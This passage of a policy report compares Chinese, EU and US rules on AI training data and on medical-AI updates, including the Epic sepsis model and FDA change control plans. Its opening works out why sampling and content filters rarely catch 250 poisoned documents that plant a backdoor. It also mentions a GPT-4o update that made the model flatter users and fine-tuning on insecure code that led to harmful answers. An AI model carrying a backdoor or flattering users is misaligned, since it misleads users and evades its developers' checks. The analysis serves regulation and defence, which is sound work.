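Poison is much rarer than this. In the experiment described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Assume that they are mixed into 260 million documents, which is what the largest model in that experiment would have learned from if each document had 1,000 tokens. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains even one poisoned document is

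1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

For a 95% chance, the sample would need about 3.1 million documents:

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 250/260,000,000) ≈ 3,100,000

One person would need about 26 years of full-time work to do this at one minute per document, and would still have to recognize the poisoned data.

The software check covers far more documents. It examines 10% of the data, or 26 million documents, about 25 of which would be poisoned. But the software searches for the listed kinds of content, which do not include a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Even if it flagged all 25, the share of acceptable documents would fall by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

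Sampling each website separately can work better. If the attacker put all 250 documents on one site with 1,000 pages, a random sample of 20 pages would include at least one of them 99.7% of the time. An attacker could avoid this by adding text to thousands of other people's pages, and a developer who treats a web archive as one source might never sample the site.

### Whom the EU's rules bind

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Its rules on data quality apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses in this category. The category also includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and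 puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

The Chinese and EU rules therefore cover largely different systems. China's standard would not apply to South's loan model, which generates no content, but the model would be high-risk in the EU. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been high-risk too, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A general chatbot falls under China's standard if a company offers it to the public there. In the EU, its developer has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the data rules for high-risk systems apply only if someone builds such a system with it.

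### What "representative" means in Article 10

Article 10 covers the data used to train a system, choose between versions of it, and test it. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, these data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal required complete data without errors, a standard few real datasets could meet. High-risk systems that involve no training must still meet the requirements for their test data.

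The data must suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and the place and setting in which it will work. For example, the kidney failure model whose training patients were 93.6% male would be hard to defend for a general hospital, where about half the patients are women, but easier to defend for a hospital whose patients were mostly men. A provider therefore has to decide what the system is for before it can judge the data.

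A dataset can match the population and still contain too few people from a small group to measure a model's errors on that group. If a group makes up 1% of a bank's customers and the bank tests its model on 10,000 typical applications, only about 100 will come from the group. If the model gets 10% of those wrong, the true error rate could easily be 6 percentage points higher or lower. For the other 9,900 applications, the uncertainty is about 0.6 points. The bank needs extra applications from the small group to measure its error rate more precisely, but adding them makes the dataset less like the population. Article 10 also requires "appropriate statistical properties" for the relevant groups, which could justify the extra applications, but it sets no minimum number.

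South's records would perfectly match its own customers, but the labels were faulty. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the quality requirements extend to labels. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or basic rights, and to take appropriate measures against them.

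Providers must also examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent." This requirement is the most likely to have exposed the fault in the hospital risk score, because the score's developers would have had to defend the assumption that spending measures medical need.

None of this guarantees a fair system, since Amsterdam checked for bias and still did not produce one. Article 10 might have led the city to notice that cases worth investigating were far more common in its training data than among ordinary applications. But a provider could notice such a mismatch and still conclude that its data were good enough.

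### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To check whether an AI system's results differ by ethnic origin or health, a provider needs data on these traits, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the AI Act's exception for such checks into a new Article 4a. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organizations that use these systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems.

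An organization may use the data only if other data, including artificial data, can't serve the same purpose. It must protect the data, keep it from outsiders, and delete it after correcting the bias. The ban on sharing makes independent checks harder, because outside researchers may have to ask the organization to run their tests for them, as journalists did in Amsterdam.

### Feedback loops and poisoning in Article 15

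Article 15 concerns the behavior of the finished system. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists accuracy, robustness (resistance to errors and faults) and cybersecurity as the main requirements. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

One paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this feedback loop can cause distribution shift, because the model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, if South's model refuses everyone with an income below 5.5 times their repayment, the bank never finds out which of them would have repaid, so its new records contain no evidence that the cutoff is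 too high.

It is less clear whether a bank's system "continues to learn" if the bank retrains its model once a year. The question may not matter much, because Article 10 requires a search for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

Article 15 also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which means tampering with a pretrained component. This goes further than China's optional check for poisoned data, but "where appropriate" is vague, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's language model usually can't inspect the pretraining data, so the Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information and technical access it will give the bank. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose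 model.

Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, but only to the extent that their formal declaration under that law covers those requirements.

### The new timetable

Both articles were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The July amendment, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed it to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the amendment moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Machinery now falls under its own law, to which the Commission must add similar requirements by August 2, 2028.

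The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

Many systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type afterward without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool on December 1, 2027 could keep selling it to new customers for years. Whether retraining the tool on new data counts as a significant change may be open to dispute. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest.

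### A fixed limit or a duty to judge

The table applies both sets of rules to four kinds of data. China's column includes the companion standard.

| Training data | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| South's loan decisions | The rules don't apply, because the model generates no content | The bank must look for bias and act on what it finds |
| A forum where 6% of posts are abusive | The developer must reject the forum | There is no fixed limit. The provider of a high-risk system must judge whether the posts suit its purpose |
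| 250 poisoned documents among 260 million | The pass rates hardly change, but the developer must inspect the model for backdoors | The provider of a high-risk system must take measures against poisoning "where appropriate" |
| Number lists written by another model | The developer must record the service, version and date | The provider of a high-risk system must have suitable practices for handling the data's origin |

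A fixed limit is easier to apply. Two reviewers who agree on which documents are bad will reach the same decision about a source, and a small company can work out the cost in advance. But the limit treats all bad content alike, so a site where 4% of pages explain how to make weapons passes, while one where 6% of pages infringe copyright fails. It can also exclude useful data. It would probably rule out 4chan, even though in one experiment adding some 4chan posts to the training data made a small model easier to correct.

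A rule that requires providers to judge whether their data is adequate can take account of a system's purpose. It also covers faults that counting bad documents would not reveal, such as using spending as a label. But providers have an interest in finding their own data adequate, and an authority that disagrees will have no number to cite.

The difference is partly one of degree. China's standard also relies on judgment, for instance by requiring a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data without giving a ratio. Europe may also get more definite measures, because the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the Act. Once the EU officially adopts such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* says the dataset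 standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

The group drafting standards for Article 10 of the EU AI Act has found the work difficult. Its head, Davenport (2025), described its progress in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The drafts had sections on poisoned data, poisoned labels and the independence of test data. Davenport asked for outside help with measures of bias. The group was not trying to standardize the exception for sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to define when using such data was "strictly necessary".

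*Standardised bias?* also objects that standards bodies may lack the legitimacy to settle questions about fundamental rights. Amsterdam had to choose between four measures of fairness that favored different groups. If a technical committee makes that choice for all of Europe, the people affected will have little say in it.

### Compliance and enforcement

There is little evidence on whether Chinese companies follow their country's standard. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because the companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly, but it gives no figures on compliance. SAMR's companion standard on training data took effect on November 1, 2025, but CSET had still not found a public copy of the full text by December 19.

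In the EU, nobody has yet had to comply with Articles 10 and 15, so there are no enforcement decisions to learn from. When the rules do apply, most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own systems. Among stand-alone systems, the Act currently provides outside assessors only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. A credit model could therefore go on sale without anyone outside the company looking at its data, although the authorities could ask for the documentation later.

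The technical standards on bias and cybersecurity are still in development, though one on quality management is finished, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

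## US rules for medical software that changes after approval

The US has regulated AI in medical devices for decades. By June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change.

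This works well for a hip implant, but a trained model may need new weights when patients, equipment or treatments change. Requiring a new application for every retraining gives the manufacturer a reason to leave an outdated model in use, but if retraining is unrestricted, the model in use will soon differ from the one the FDA reviewed. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, says manufacturers mostly keep their models fixed after authorization. It also points out that the FDA's database of harmful incidents can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, which is not a reportable event.

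### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's alerts caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and it correctly raised no alert for 83% of the others.

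Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, which is close to the rate in the study:

- The model flags 0.33 × 70 ≈ 23 of them and misses 47.
- It also flags 0.17 × 930 ≈ 158 patients who don't have sepsis.

About one in eight alerts is correct. MedCity News (2021) said the AUROC of 0.63 meant that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but in this example it classifies about 80% correctly. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would classify 93% of patients correctly.

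Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its timing differently (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis, which the researcher considered imprecise and not very meaningful clinically. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well because its input reflected the doctor's judgment.

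The study showed that the model performed poorly at Michigan under a clinical definition of sepsis. It could not show how much of the shortfall came from the definition and how much from differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's, because that would have required applying both definitions to both groups of patients. It also could not show whether the model was getting worse with age, because it tested the model only once, soon after release.

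Later evidence suggests that performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model in which scores ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

A reviewer who saw Epic's list of inputs and its definition of sepsis could have questioned both without running the model. Hospitals could have found the shortfall by testing the model on their own patients, but many adopt such tools without doing so.

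### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different type of model that hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two versions on the same patients.

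The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The table shows how the new version performed when the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they studied.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
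|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. The last column matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless the hospital has the result of a common blood test. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without that result. If these patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70).

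All four systems had fine-tuned the new version, so the study can't separate the effect of local data from that of Epic's redesign. The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was, because the researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt both orders. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

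In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. Neither study measured whether the model became less accurate over time, so this history is better evidence that a model needs adapting to each hospital than that its accuracy declines.

Federal law exempts some software that advises doctors, so not every sepsis model needs the FDA's authorization. If a model does need it, replacing the first version with the second would normally require a new application. Fine-tuning the model at each hospital could require more applications.

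### Approving changes in advance

The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA staff explained in a webinar that the law covers all types of device.

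The agency explains what AI manufacturers should submit in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and what the device should achieve after it.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer describes how it will make, test and release each change.
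3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The third part addresses a risk that OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o. An update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and it passed its tests, but it made the model flatter users.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of the patients the device is approved for. The device must keep its intended use. The plan must also state whether software or people will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan could therefore include fine-tuning at each hospital, as with Epic's model.

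The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the plan is authorized. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

### What the protocol has to cover

The protocol is the longest part, and the FDA divides it into four subjects.

| Subject | What the manufacturer should describe |
|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and label new cases, whether they represent the intended patients, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers |
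| Retraining | What will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or a change in the patients, and which parts of the model may change |
| Evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance |
| Release | How it will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, return to an earlier version |

The FDA's suggested questions about data cover several faults that data review can find. One is whether the method for determining the correct answers has changed since the original application. Another is what prevents people from maliciously adding or deleting records. Access controls would help against an outsider, but not against errors or poison in records that a hospital supplied in good faith.

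The FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate an updated model by comparing it with both the original and the version just before it. Comparing it with the original guards against gradual drift of the kind that was possible with GPT-4o's frequent updates.

If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the result and must not release the update. The protocol also covers conventional software checks, including tests of whether the new model disrupts the device's other functions.

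### From a plan to an update

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a model analyzes an intensive care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a fixed margin of the original's.

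The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 points. The manufacturer must show that the new model's sensitivity is above 88%, allowing for chance. It tests the retrained model on 1,000 emergencies and the model detects 895:

89.5% ± 1.9 points, or 87.6% to 91.4%

The lower end is below 88%, so the update fails. With 2,000 emergencies and the same 89.5%, the range would be 88.2% to 90.8%, and the update would meet this condition. The plan therefore has to set the test size in advance. Otherwise, a manufacturer could keep adding cases until the result was good enough.

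In the FDA's first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labeling, tells users, records the change and releases the new model without another application.

In the second scenario, false alarms and sensitivity stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer has to apply again because the plan didn't mention prediction and contained no method for testing it. Doctors might also treat a patient differently if they believed the alarm was a forecast.

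A planned change can also need fresh approval. In another example, the manufacturer of a model that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one it promised. It must then submit a new application. A code reviewer might find nothing unusual in the update, and the model could pass every test against the new standard.

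A few manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated model had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the earlier version for particular groups of patients.

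### How many devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, at 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025.

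These figures conflict, since 28 devices in 2024 and 22 in 2025 already add up to 50. The researchers must have used different rules for what counts as an AI device or as evidence of a plan. The FDA's database also did not match the public summaries for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

The summaries often leave out information a hospital would want before buying. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined had public information on all four elements they looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates. Among devices with a notification plan, 30% used direct messages and 70% used changes to labels or instructions, which a doctor who had used the device for years might not reread.

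The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or how much the data would have to change to trigger retraining. Summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity for only 26 of the 168 devices from 2024, and patients' sex for 73.

The FDA sees far more than the public does, and companies can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. The gaps therefore don't show that manufacturers failed to collect the data or plan the monitoring. But a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the training patients resembled its own, and the Michigan results show how much the resemblance can matter.

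### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA recently updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, changes that the Congressional Research Service describes as somewhat deregulatory. But it refused a petition to waive premarket review for software that finds abnormalities in medical images. According to the radiology review, the refusal confirmed that the FDA prefers to manage updates to such software through change control plans.

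The rules for monitoring after release are less settled. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance. A change control plan can include monitoring, but most authorized AI devices have no such plan.

### Substantial modification in the EU

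The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance. A provider must first show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

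The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect a high-risk AI system's compliance with the EU AI Act. New training data could also affect compliance, since the Act has requirements for data quality.

myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces the exception. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The recital describes such systems as adapting automatically. A manufacturer whose engineers retrain a model once a year may therefore fall outside this exception, but the general definition would probably lead to the same result because it covers only unplanned changes.

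Both systems would treat the intensive care alarm in much the same way. Planned retraining that reduced false alarms would need no new assessment, while a new claim to predict emergencies would probably change the intended purpose. The ventilator model is harder to classify. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be. If the provider had promised only to use "suitable clinical standards", it could argue that switching standards was part of the plan. An FDA reviewer can demand more detail before authorizing such a plan.

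The AI Act's concept also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two tests. The high-risk rules don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, which leaves time for guidance.

### Whether the approach can extend to language models

The intensive care alarm uses a few inputs to perform one task. A general-purpose language model can answer almost any question, and its developer may not know in advance what the next version will do better or worse. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI. In March, it gave RecovryAI's app for patients "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers and faster review but is not permission to sell.

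In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess such devices before and after release. Patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments on it, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The paper proposes rating a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports this approach but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products or discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

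The case for extending change control plans is that the FDA authorizes a product for a stated use, even if the model inside it can do much more. Consider an app that answers questions from patients recovering from knee surgery. Its manufacturer could list 20 kinds of question, define when the app must tell a patient to call a doctor, and repeat the same tests whenever it updated the model. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to each kind of question are dangerous, the manufacturer would need 2,995 independent answers per kind with none dangerous, by the calculation used earlier for road signs, or 59,900 in total. Checking them would be expensive but possible, especially if software did the first pass and doctors reviewed the doubtful cases.

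The manufacturer might not have to list every change to the model either. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied how to measure how much a general-purpose model's behavior changes when it is modified, for example by comparing its answers with the original's one by one, to help decide when it counts as a new model. A medical regulator could similarly set a limit on how much a model's behavior may change and require a new application for any update that exceeded it.

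One objection is that such tests cover only the behavior someone thought to measure. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers about subjects other than programming, and the knee app could show a similar side effect outside its 20 kinds of question. Patients will also ask about things the manufacturer didn't list, such as chest pain or suicidal thoughts. The app could refuse to discuss them, but a refusal could be dangerous in an emergency, so the manufacturer would have to test those cases too.

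The protocol requires an account of the training data and the retraining, but if a manufacturer rents its model from another company, that company may keep this information secret. A contract could give the manufacturer or the FDA access to it. Without that access, the plan would have to depend almost entirely on behavioral testing.

Some critics want to abandon the device framework and regulate generative AI more like a health care provider. This would suit a system with many uses better than a list of planned changes would, since a medical license doesn't specify every question a doctor may answer. But licensing by exam relies on a doctor's knowledge changing little from week to week, whereas an update can change a model's answers to thousands of patients overnight.

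Change control plans therefore look workable for a language model with a narrow medical use, provided the manufacturer decides when the model changes. They work poorly for a general chatbot, because nobody can write pass marks for all its medical uses. A manufacturer can gain some control over changes by staying with one version of a supplier's model, but the supplier may withdraw that version. The manufacturer would then have to switch to a model that did not exist when the FDA authorized the plan.
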